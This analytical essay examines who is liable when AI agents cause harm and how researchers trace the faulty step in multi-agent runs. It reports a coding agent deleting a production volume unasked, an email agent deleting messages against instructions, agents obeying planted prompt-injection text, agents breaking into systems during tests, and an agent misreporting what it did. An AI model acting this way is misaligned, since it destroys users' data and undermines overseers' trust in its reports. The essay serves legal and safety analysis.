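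Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that American tort law can deal with most harm from agents if courts and legislators adjust it. He writes that developers have a duty to make reliable software and a duty to tell users how to rely on it safely. Deployers have no single duty that comes from using AI. They owe the usual duties of their role, such as a doctor's duty to patients or a driver's duty to other road users.

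**Breach.** American courts often decide whether a defendant was careless with the Learned Hand test, which takes its name from a judge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

**B < P × L**

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it lowers the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a cloud host expects one mistaken deletion a year, costing $50,000, and a 48-hour delay would prevent it 80% of the time. The expected saving is 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000 a year. If the delay costs $20,000 a year, leaving it out is careless. If it also disrupts customers' automated scripts, bringing the total cost to $60,000 a year, leaving it out is reasonable.

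For Railway, the dispute would mostly be about the disruption to scripts, since it had already built a delay for its website. Railway extended the delay to the API after the deletion, but that might not help the rental company, because American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence. If they did, companies would have a reason to leave dangers in place.

Herbosch would ask whether a deployer chose a suitable agent and supervised it properly. He would expect more care from a deployer that better understood the agent's limits. He would relax the standard somewhat for people who supervise repetitive work, because frequent warnings make anyone less attentive. A deployer that knowingly accepted a risk may also lose its claim against the developer.

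The Taskforce takes a similar approach to developers. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. But Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that the developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for uses it could not have foreseen. That exception would not help Anthropic much in a case like PocketOS, because Anthropic sells its models for coding.

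**Factual cause.** The claimant must show a probability above 50% that the breach was a but-for cause of the loss. This seems possible for the API, because Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could have cancelled it. It is much harder for the model, because even a well-trained model sometimes makes mistakes, so evidence of poor training does not show that better training would have prevented this mistake.

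Some courts allow a claim for the loss of a chance. Suppose a delay would have given the rental company a 40% chance of avoiding its $100,000 loss. Under the ordinary rule it gets nothing because 40% is below the threshold, but under a loss-of-chance rule it could get $40,000. Herbosch would like courts to use such rules more widely. Courts currently apply them mainly to medical negligence, and he accepts that other victims of AI will struggle to prove causation.

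### Unexpected choices and planted text

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a careless party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. An adult who gives a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops it on someone's foot. Leaving a powerful token in a readable file is careless because someone might use it to damage the account. This happened to PocketOS, although its own agent, rather than a thief, used the token.

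Most disputes about the scope of liability are decided by what the defendant could have foreseen, which depends on how broadly one describes the harm. In the PocketOS case, the deletion of live data was foreseeable after the Replit incident, but the route the agent took was much less foreseeable.

Herbosch writes that a defendant must have been able to foresee the category of harm, but not the precise events. That would favour the rental company. But he relies partly on the premise that current AI systems do specific tasks with easily identified risks, which fits a tool for reading medical scans better than an agent with command-line access. He accepts that more autonomous systems might cause kinds of harm nobody could foresee. Even so, a deployer can find out what a credential allows, and so can foresee many of the harms an agent could do with it.

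Defendants may also point to an intervening act, a later act that may relieve an earlier party of responsibility. Hart and Honoré, the legal philosophers behind the idea of the NESS test, argued that another person's free, deliberate and informed act normally has this effect. In their example, someone carelessly drops a lit cigarette in the undergrowth and starts a fire. As the flames are dying, someone else pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré conclude that only the second person caused the forest fire. An extraordinary coincidence can also relieve the earlier party.

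An agent's unexpected choice fits this account poorly. Courts treat software as a tool, so there is no other person whose free act could release the company that built or used it from liability. The company would have to argue that the agent's behaviour was an extraordinary coincidence, which becomes less plausible with each reported deletion.

Defendants have a better argument when an attacker planted the text, because the attacker does act freely and deliberately. But a deliberate act does not relieve someone of liability if their duty was to guard against it. In 1948 an English court held a decorator liable after he left a house unlocked and a thief stole jewellery from it. Under the *Restatement*, liability similarly depends on whether the later act was one of the risks that made the earlier conduct careless.

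On that approach, Cline would find it hard to use the attacker's independent act as a defence, because the reason to act on Khan's warning was to prevent such an attack. The deployer of the last agent in a long chain would have a better defence if it had no reason to expect the planted text.

Herbosch doubts that intervening acts will matter much in cases about AI. He relies on the theory of "enabling torts", under which a party can be liable for carelessly making someone else's carelessness possible. Some legal scholars criticise this theory, but he also argues on practical grounds that if a deployer's carelessness relieved the developer of liability, the developer would gain more from making deployers look careless than from making the agent safer.

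**California's rule on autonomous AI.** California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

In *AB 316* (2025), the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported no examples of this defence succeeding, but it described an attempt by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

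Business groups feared that AB 316 would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. An agent maker could still try to show that nobody could have foreseen a deletion, or that the deployer was careless with a token. AB 316 removes one excuse but doesn't make anyone automatically liable, because a claimant must still prove a duty, a breach and a recoverable loss.

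The rule also may not cover an infrastructure provider. Railway did not develop or modify the PocketOS agent, and it is unclear whether Railway "used" the agent by receiving its request. If California law applied, Railway might therefore still be able to argue that a "rogue customer AI" caused the loss. It would then have to answer the separate claim that its API was unsafe.

### Why an employer's liability does not carry over

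Under vicarious liability, an employer must usually pay when an employee carelessly harms someone in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised the employee well. This liability can cover acts the employer did not authorise, and even acts it prohibited, if they are closely enough connected with the job.

No one can be vicariously liable for an AI system under English law, as the law firm Enyo Law explains in its summary of the Taskforce's statement. Vicarious liability needs someone else who committed the wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person. The doctrine therefore does not cover an agent that deletes data while trying to finish its task, although it seems to suit that case. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully, for example a programmer who carelessly gives an agent a powerful credential.

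A client can therefore be worse off when an agent replaces a human. If a company's employee carelessly deletes the client's data, the client needs to prove only the employee's carelessness. If the company's agent does the same, the client has to prove fault in decisions made by people at the company, such as how they supervised the agent, and they may have made those decisions carefully.

Courts could narrow this difference with non-delegable duties, which a party must ensure are properly carried out even if someone else does the work. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce's final statement expanded on these duties. English courts impose them only in limited situations, such as a hospital's care of its patients, so an ordinary software customer probably couldn't rely on one.

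### When an agent is a defective product

In product liability, the claimant has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. American courts have sometimes treated software as a service, but Herbosch expects them to accept agents as products. They distinguish three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a faulty sensor in a self-driving car. The maker is liable however careful it was.
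- A design defect makes every copy less safe than it should be. Some courts ask what safety an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
- A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Most agent failures look like design or warning defects. If Cursor could have made its harness pause before every command to delete storage, PocketOS could present that pause as a reasonable alternative design. PocketOS would have to show that the pause would have caught a request sent directly to Railway's API, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This test is close to negligence, so product liability is less strict here than it is reputed to be.

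Herbosch proposes treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable however careful they had been. This would help claimants who can show that the data was faulty, but a model can also make mistakes when its training data has no faults. Herbosch knows of no established case law that classifies data this way.

Even if product liability applied, it might not help the rental company. Herbosch concedes that American product liability does not cover purely economic loss. A company that lost a day's bookings therefore generally could not use it, though someone injured by an agent-controlled machine could.

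### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Earlier products remain under the old rules, but a product can count as new if it is substantially modified, including by a software update or an AI system's continued learning. An agent released before the deadline could therefore come under the new rules later.

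Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if nobody proves they were careless. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. If a defective model makes an agent defective, the injured person may be able to claim from both the agent maker and the model developer.

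Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company like PocketOS would get nothing. The directive also excludes purely economic loss and the loss of data that someone uses for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately. A self-employed person who keeps client files and family photographs in one database could not claim for losing it.

Someone whose agent deletes only family photographs has a better claim. They could recover the cost of restoring the files, unless they had a free backup or the supplier restored them. But if an OpenClaw agent deleted someone's private email, as one did to Yue, the victim might have no manufacturer to claim from, because the directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that sold a product containing OpenClaw could still be liable for defects in the software.

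A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The court must consider foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products and any ability to learn. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", according to the directive's explanatory text. A manufacturer also cannot make a defective product safe merely by listing its dangers, so an agent maker could not rely on a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

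The directive also makes defects easier to prove:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works.

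The defendant may challenge each presumption. A defendant also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence for some products. The defence would be difficult to use in a case about prompt injection, which researchers and companies have discussed for years.

An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the harm. The injured person's carelessness can reduce it, for example if they failed to install an update. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability toward the injured person.

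Together, these rules solve many of the problems of proving claims against agent makers. But they protect individuals, while the losses in the PocketOS and Replit cases fell mainly on businesses and their data.

### The European directive that never became law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have shifted part of the burden of proof by letting courts presume, in some cases, a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. Unlike the product liability rules, it would have covered businesses as well as individuals. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

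A rental company in Europe therefore has to rely on ordinary national law on contracts and negligence. The proposal could have made it easier to connect a fault to the harm, but it would not have given the company a new right to compensation for economic loss where national law gave none.

Politicians reopened the question after agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in a debate in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced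 AI?*

The AI Act lets regulators demand information from a developer and fine it, but the fine does not compensate a business that lost money, which has to rely on liability rules instead. The critics also have a point about testing, because a manufacturer is not liable under the product liability directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer might use this defence if an unreleased agent escaped from a test and damaged someone's files.

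The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers development and testing. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Neither idea had become law by the time of the October debate.

### Whether chains of agents defeat proof

Herbosch mostly discusses one developer and one deployer, and admits that this simplifies the supply chain. Anita Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that the simplification hides the hardest problem, which is that when an agent chooses other companies' agents while it works, there may be no person who selected that combination.

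Suppose the office manager's invoice reminders now involve three companies. A coordinating agent from company X picks a lookup agent from company Y and a mailing agent from company Z. The lookup agent returns a customer's private notes along with the invoice, the coordinating agent passes the notes on, and the mailing agent sends them to a different customer. Each agent does more or less what its maker designed it to do.

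Srinivasan sees three legal difficulties. First, product liability rules for manufacturers that assemble components assume that someone chose the components in advance, but Company X never chose the other two agents. Second, employer-style liability requires that someone authorised the agent's specific actions, and here no person did. Third, to hold several companies liable, a court must know what each contributed, but the companies often keep no record of what passed between their agents.

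The second difficulty is weaker than she suggests. Employers can be liable for acts they did not authorise, so the lack of specific authorisation would not by itself defeat vicarious liability. The more basic problem is that the AI agent is not a person who can commit a wrong.

Her argument about evidence is stronger. Herbosch answers doubts about causation by arguing that claimants need only show what probably happened, but without a record they may be unable to do even that. If the rental company can prove that one of three agents corrupted its bookings, but not which one, the probability that any particular agent did it might be about a third. A claim against any one of them would then fail.

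In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man. One of them hit him in the eye, but he could not show which. The court held both liable unless one could prove that his shot had not caused the injury. The same rule would help a claimant against companies X, Y and Z if all three had been careless, but not if only one had.

English courts can sometimes accept proof that a defendant materially contributed to a harm, rather than requiring proof that the harm would not have happened without that contribution. The Taskforce discusses this rule in its final statement. The rule suits harm that builds up from several sources, such as many agents overloading a server, better than harm caused by a single command from an unknown agent.

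Herbosch and Srinivasan also propose similar remedies. Herbosch suggests shifting the burden of proof, partly because this would give companies a reason to keep good logs. Srinivasan wants a legal duty to record every handover between agents, and a standard identity that links each agent to its developer. She also wants legislators to say how companies share liability. One option she gives is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible, unless that developer shows otherwise.

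That presumption would give the injured person somewhere to start, and the coordinating agent's developer is well placed to keep records. But the presumption could be unfair to a developer whose agent chose a reputable service that failed without warning. It would also encourage companies to limit their agents to a few approved partners. This might make harm less likely, but it would make it harder for new companies to compete.

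The PocketOS case doesn't support Srinivasan's argument, because it involved only one agent, and Crane and Railway both described the request it sent. For claims like the rental company's, the limits on recovering economic loss and the terms of contracts matter more than uncertainty about which agent did the damage. The Cline case, with its unidentified attacker, is closer to her concern.

### Dividing the loss

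If the rental company overcomes these obstacles, a court still has to divide the loss. Suppose the loss is $100,000, and the court finds the deployer 50% at fault, the cloud host 25%, the agent maker 15%, and the rental company itself 10% for keeping no copy of its bookings. The model developer is not at fault, and the deployer is bankrupt and cannot pay anything.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The host pays $25,000 and the agent maker $15,000. The rental company bears its own $10,000 and the deployer's unpaid $50,000.

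Under joint and several liability, the rental company can collect the full $90,000 for which others are responsible from any one defendant, who can then seek contribution from the rest. If the host pays the full amount, it can recover $15,000 from the agent maker but nothing from the deployer, so it ends up paying $75,000 although it was only 25% at fault.

Some legal systems divide the missing share among the remaining parties. If the host and the agent maker split the deployer's $50,000 in proportion to their fault, 25 to 15, the host takes on another $31,250 and the agent maker another $18,750. If the rental company is included, with a proportion of 10, it takes on another $10,000, the host $25,000 and the agent maker $15,000.

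| Rule for the deployer's unpaid share | Host pays | Agent maker pays | Rental company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability: the rental company bears it | $25,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several: the host bears it | $75,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Host and agent maker divide it | $56,250 | $33,750 | $10,000 |
| All three divide it | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

The rental company's share of the loss ranges from $10,000 to $60,000, although the court's findings about fault are the same in every row. Joint and several liability protects an injured party that had little control over the other parties' finances. It also makes large companies attractive defendants, even when their share of the fault is small.

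The EU directive requires joint and several liability when more than one company is liable for the same damage, and leaves contributions between them mostly to national law. Under an exception for small software makers, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can agree by contract not to recover anything from that company. The injured person can still claim the full amount from either company.

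## Finding the step that went wrong

To recover damages from one of several companies, a claimant may have to show whose agent probably caused the loss. Developers need to know the same thing to prevent a repeat. Both have to work from the trace of the failed run. Reading it to identify the agent and the step at fault is called failure attribution. People do this slowly. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts needed about half an hour for a run of some 33 steps. Researchers therefore try to have language models do the work, and call a model in this role a judge.

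An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails. An agent can fail silently, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. The step that looks worst in the trace may therefore just be where an earlier mistake became visible.

### Two definitions of the faulty step

Zhang and colleagues introduced the task in 2025 with a benchmark called Who&When. They look for the decisive error, which Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define formally. In words, the definition is:

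**Decisive error** = the earliest step *i* such that correcting step *i*, and letting the run continue from there, leads to success

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the step at which failure becomes inevitable, which could be called the point of no return:

**Point of no return** = the earliest step *t* such that every possible continuation after step *t* fails

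Suppose a travel-booking agent misreads a date at step 3, has several chances to check it, and buys a non-refundable ticket at step 10. The decisive error is at step 3 and the point of no return is at step 10. The decisive error never comes later than the point of no return. At least one continuation still succeeds just before the point of no return, so a different action at that step could have made the run succeed.

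If success in the PocketOS case means that the volume survives, the decisive error was the agent's choice to fix the credential mismatch by deleting a volume when it could have reported the problem. The deletion was still avoidable after that choice, because the agent had yet to find a token and could have checked what the volume held before sending the request. The point of no return was the delete request, which Railway's API carried out at once.

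The answer also depends on what counts as the failure.

| Failure | Decisive error | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| The volume is gone | The agent's choice to delete a volume | The delete request |
| The data is unavailable on Saturday morning | The same choice | The last moment when Railway could still have restored the data in time |
| The data is lost for good | None, because this did not happen | None |

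The middle row relies on Cooper's statement that recovery took about half an hour once he knew of the problem. If that is right, Saturday's outage could still have been prevented after the deletion on Friday.

The choice of definition therefore affects who looks at fault. Reporting the decisive error draws attention to the model and the harness, and so to Anthropic and Cursor. Reporting the point of no return draws attention to a request that Railway accepted without delay, or to Railway's slow recovery. Now that the API waits 48 hours, the same request would no longer be the point of no return, although the agent would have done the same thing.

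When one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to verify facts, misses the mistake, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the missed check, because the run was still recoverable until then. By that rule, if Cursor's "Destructive Guardrails" were supposed to catch requests like this one, the faulty step is the guardrails' failure to stop it.

### The 2025 baseline

Who&When contains 184 failed runs. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a fixed team of agents with one coordinator, and 126 from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task. The tasks are questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Experts chose the faulty agent and step for each run by consensus. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a judge:

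- **Whole log at once:** the judge reads the full log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge receives one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers the origin of the failure.
- **Repeated halving:** the judge picks the half of the log that contains the error, then the half of that half, until one step is left.

Liao and colleagues compiled results for all three, partly from earlier papers and partly from their own runs with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

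| Method | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step | CaptainAgent, agent | CaptainAgent, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

Reading the whole log was clearly the best way to find the agent. No method was good at finding the step, and on the CaptainAgent runs all three did worse than chance. The original study had similar results, which Chen and colleagues quote as 51.1% to 54.3% for the agent and 12.5% to 13.5% for the step.

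Part of the weakness is that errors compound over repeated judgments. Finding one step in a 32-step log by repeated halving takes five choices, so a judge that is right 80% of the time at each choice reaches the correct step in only 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 33% of runs. A judge that reads step by step and stops at the first step it objects to may stop too soon. If it wrongly objects to 5% of harmless steps and the real error is at step 21, it has a 64% chance of stopping before reaching it. Judging the whole log at once avoids both problems, but the log must fit into the model's context. According to *SAFARI*, some logs are now too long for even the largest context windows. Its method gives the judge tools to search the log and read parts of it.

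### What fuller traces add

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judge that a developer could not reliably find the fault from such a log in at least 21% of the 184 runs. They built a benchmark of 220 failed runs that includes the missing material: the exact input to each model call, the tool results, the agents' configuration and the system's code. The runs come from Magentic-One, CaptainAgent and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent.

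They then removed parts of the record to see how much each mattered. The judge, GPT-4o, could look up individual steps as it worked.

| What the judge could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except task and system descriptions | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improved accuracy by 22% for identifying the agent at fault and by 76% for identifying the step. These are relative gains, equal to about 12 and 13 percentage points. Even with full traces, the judge named the wrong step in 70% of runs.

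The model's inputs matter because the same output can have different causes. Yue's email agent deleted messages after she had told it to wait. From the outputs alone, the model appears to have ignored her instruction. If Huang is right that the agent's memory system had dropped the instruction, the logged inputs would show that the model no longer had it, and the fault would lie in the harness.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in some systems. In the Magentic-One runs, the judge found 8% of the faulty steps in the first third of the run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until later steps fail, while a late error often has a failed command or contradictory evidence near it. A judge may therefore be least useful for finding early mistakes, which are also the ones human readers need the most help with.

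The results also depended on the judge seeing the correct solution to the task or the outcome of the software tests. Without this information, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. The failure is clear when an agent deletes a database, but people investigating a doubtful financial analysis may not know what the right answer was.

### Several faulty agents

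Many benchmarks allow only one culprit per run. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents a small specialised model that can identify several. For each step, the model uses what came before, which helps to show whether the step was reasonable, and what came after, which shows its effects. It combines each agent's steps into a description of that agent's behaviour and gives each agent a separate probability of being at fault. It can then report all the agents it classifies as faulty or only the most likely one.

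Jiang and colleagues tested the version with several culprits on 600 runs from the Aegis benchmark. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which penalises both blaming innocent agents and missing faulty ones. ASCon scored 86.5% for naming the faulty agents, about the same as a language model trained on the benchmark. When the task also required matching each agent with the right type of mistake, ASCon scored 31.8% and the language model scored 17.9%.

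A method can get a relatively high F1 score while blaming agents that did nothing wrong, which matters a great deal to the companies whose agents are blamed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested a rule that blames every agent in every Aegis run. The rule's F1 score was 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0% in the paper's test. When only answers that named exactly the right set of agents counted, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

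Jiang and colleagues tested ASCon on 790 test runs from a collection called TracerTraj, each with a single agent at fault. ASCon identified the right agent in 81.0% of runs and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, those figures fell to 45.7% and 20.1%. ASCon was more useful there as an aid to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raising that model's step accuracy from 22.3% to 43.5% when its predictions were added to the input.

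### Following an error through the run

Liao and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, tries to separate the original mistake from its consequences. It starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. A language model then goes through these steps in order and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat the same failed action. The two searches produce at most four candidate steps, and the model picks the one whose repair it predicts would have made the run succeed.

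Using GPT-4o, the method found the right agent in 74.1% of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When and the right step in 32.8%. On the CaptainAgent runs, the figures were 66.7% and 50.0%. These results are much better than the 2025 baseline with the same model, so a good part of the early weakness came from how researchers used the judge. The lead over the best earlier method is less certain, because on the Magentic-One runs it was 3.45 percentage points, or two runs out of 58.

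Tracing the error contributed most to the method's accuracy. Without it, step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs fell to 1.7%. The choice of model also mattered. Three newer models all did worse than GPT-4o, possibly because the method's instructions suit GPT-4o better.

### Whether the benchmarks have the right answers

All these scores measure agreement with an answer key, and experts often disagree about what the key should contain. In a study by In and colleagues, three specialists marked every step they considered failure-inducing in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Their judgments depended heavily on how they thought the agents should have approached the task. An expert who expected the agents to search the web first would object to a step that started with code, while another would find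 the same step acceptable.

In and colleagues conclude that a run often has no single true faulty step, and that earlier studies underrated language models by assuming one. The first point is convincing, but their figures may overstate how often this happens, because they let the experts mark as many steps as they liked and did not ask the narrower question of which step was the earliest decisive one. Chen and colleagues did ask for one step, using their definition, and their three annotators agreed moderately well before discussing the difficult cases (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the second point, In and colleagues scored models on how well they ranked the suspicious steps. A good ranking helps a developer decide which steps to check, but it does not establish which step a court should blame.

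Another way to get a reliable answer key is to create the error. Each of the 12,326 failed runs in *Who&When Pro* exactly repeats the beginning of a successful run, followed by one inserted mistake. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only insertions that turned success into failure. The inserted step is therefore a cause of the failure by construction, regardless of expert judgment.

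But inserted mistakes can leave clues to their location that real ones do not. Xu and Gao examined 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was therefore right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao also trained judges on these runs. The judges scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error.

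A related problem appears in a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones. A simple program that looked at the words of one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 50.3%. The program found 65.7% of the inserted errors and GPT-4.1 found 48.1%, but on natural errors the program found only 20.0%, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. TracerTraj also includes inserted faults, according to *AgenTracer*, which may be one reason ASCon did much worse on Who&When. Someone investigating a real incident needs a judge that can find natural errors, and a judge's score on inserted errors is a poor guide to that.

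### Running the failure again

Both definitions concern what would have happened if a step had been different, which nobody can read directly from a log. The direct test is counterfactual replay, which means restoring the situation just before the suspect step, changing that step and letting the run continue. Liao and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate what a repair would have achieved.

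Chen and colleagues reran their systems, testing up to three candidate steps for each failure. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They checked only the three steps after each correction, because many runs would have failed later for other reasons and longer reruns added random variation. They define the faulty step as the one at which failure became inevitable, but their test can only show that a correction helped locally.

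A rerun may differ from the original by chance, even if the investigator changes nothing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a simulated environment where tool calls sometimes failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that the model could not cause any difference. They then saved 24 situations, restored them and compared what followed with the original run. When 5% of tool calls failed, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original. When 20% failed, 20 did.

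The saved copies had matching digital fingerprints, the usual check that their contents are identical. But they left out the position of the random-number generator, so different tool calls failed after a restart. Five copies of each situation all agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. Saving the generator's position removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final result of a task, although a language model might have reacted to them where the script did not.

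A model on another company's servers is harder to control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model with the same random seed, and none of the four repeated calls gave the same answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeats matched. These samples are small, but most investigators of an incident like PocketOS would be working with a model on another company's servers.

If exact replay is impossible, an investigator can run the same situation many times, with and without a change, and compare how often the harm occurs. Suppose that, in an accurate copy of the PocketOS situation, the agent deletes a volume in 15 of 100 runs, but in only 1 of 100 when its instructions forbid all destructive commands. If that rule never provokes a deletion, it would have prevented about 14 of every 15, or 93%. A court that asks whether the harm would probably have been avoided could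 use that figure. If the rule had only reduced the deletions to 9 in 100, it would have prevented about 6 of every 15, or 40%, which is below the usual threshold.

Reruns are less useful for finding a point of no return, because no number of failures proves that every continuation would fail. After 100 failures in a row, the true chance of success could still be about 3%.

**The services an agent used may no longer behave as they did.** Railway's API now delays deletions, so sending it the same request today would not reproduce what happened in April. An investigator would need a simulation of the old API, and the other parties could dispute its accuracy. A simulation is also the only safe way to rerun a step that deletes data or sends email.

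If an investigator removes a mistake from the agent's history but leaves its effects in the files, the agent faces damage that its history does not explain. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such a test measures only the effect of the agent reading the mistake in its history. To measure the mistake's whole effect, the investigator has to go back to a point before it happened or repair the files too.

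### From a faulty step to a responsible party

Failure attribution can only identify steps in the trace. PocketOS stored the token before the run began, and Railway had designed its API long before that. Both actions were but-for causes of the outage, but neither definition can identify them because they weren't steps in the run. Failure attribution also can't identify damage left by an earlier session. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the ChainSWE benchmark, in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a clean copy of the code but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.

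Identifying the agent that failed also doesn't identify the company responsible. If the judge reports that the coding agent failed at the delete request, the cause might be Anthropic's training, Cursor's instructions or a missing approval prompt.

Some of the labels depend on a judgment about duty. Chen and colleagues blame a checker that misses a mistake because checking was its job. Liao and colleagues' judge follows rules on whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. Such rules suit developers, who want to know what to repair. But a company that receives the result as a neutral finding of fact may not notice that someone has already decided who should have done what. Du and Chen's Audita system reports that decision separately.

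A judge that identifies the right agent two times out of three is useful to a developer, who loses an hour checking the wrong component when the judge is wrong. But with that error rate, it would be unfair to make a company pay based on the judge's finding alone.

### The agent's own explanation

Asking the agent seems to give investigators another source. After the deletion, Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had acted. The reply begins with a quotation in capitals, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and continues, "and that's exactly what I did". It then lists rules the agent had broken and ends with four failings, including running a destructive action without being asked. Crane called this a confession and presented it as "the agent on the record, in writing".

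The model wrote its reply after the event, when its context contained the delete command, presumably the command's result, and a request for a reason. A model will usually give a reason when asked. It has no log of its earlier processing to consult, so it may be offering the explanation that best fits the visible record, much as an outside reader would. Agents can also be wrong about what they did. Ash, for example, reported that it had removed a password that was still in its owner's mailbox.

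Crane has not published the exact words of his question, so the capitalised phrase may be one of PocketOS's rules for the agent or may come from his own message. If he had just accused the agent of guessing, its admission that it guessed would be very weak evidence that it did.

A model's verdict can also depend on who appears to have written what it is judging. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues (2026), who showed models the same false claims, made to look as if they came from different sources. The models openly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory file than when it appeared among their own thoughts. An agent's review of its own run is therefore not neutral. An investigator could show the same trace to a different model, as another agent's work, and compare the two reviews.

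Most of the PocketOS confession consists of claims that someone could check without trusting the agent.

| Claim in the reply | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked for the deletion | The user's messages; Crane and Railway agree on this |
| The instructions banned destructive git commands | The text of the instructions |
| It did not read Railway's documentation first | No such request in the trace before the deletion |
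| It did not check whether the environments shared the volume | The same |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | Reasoning written before the deletion, if any exists |
| It violated every principle it had | Nothing; this is a judgement, and too broad |

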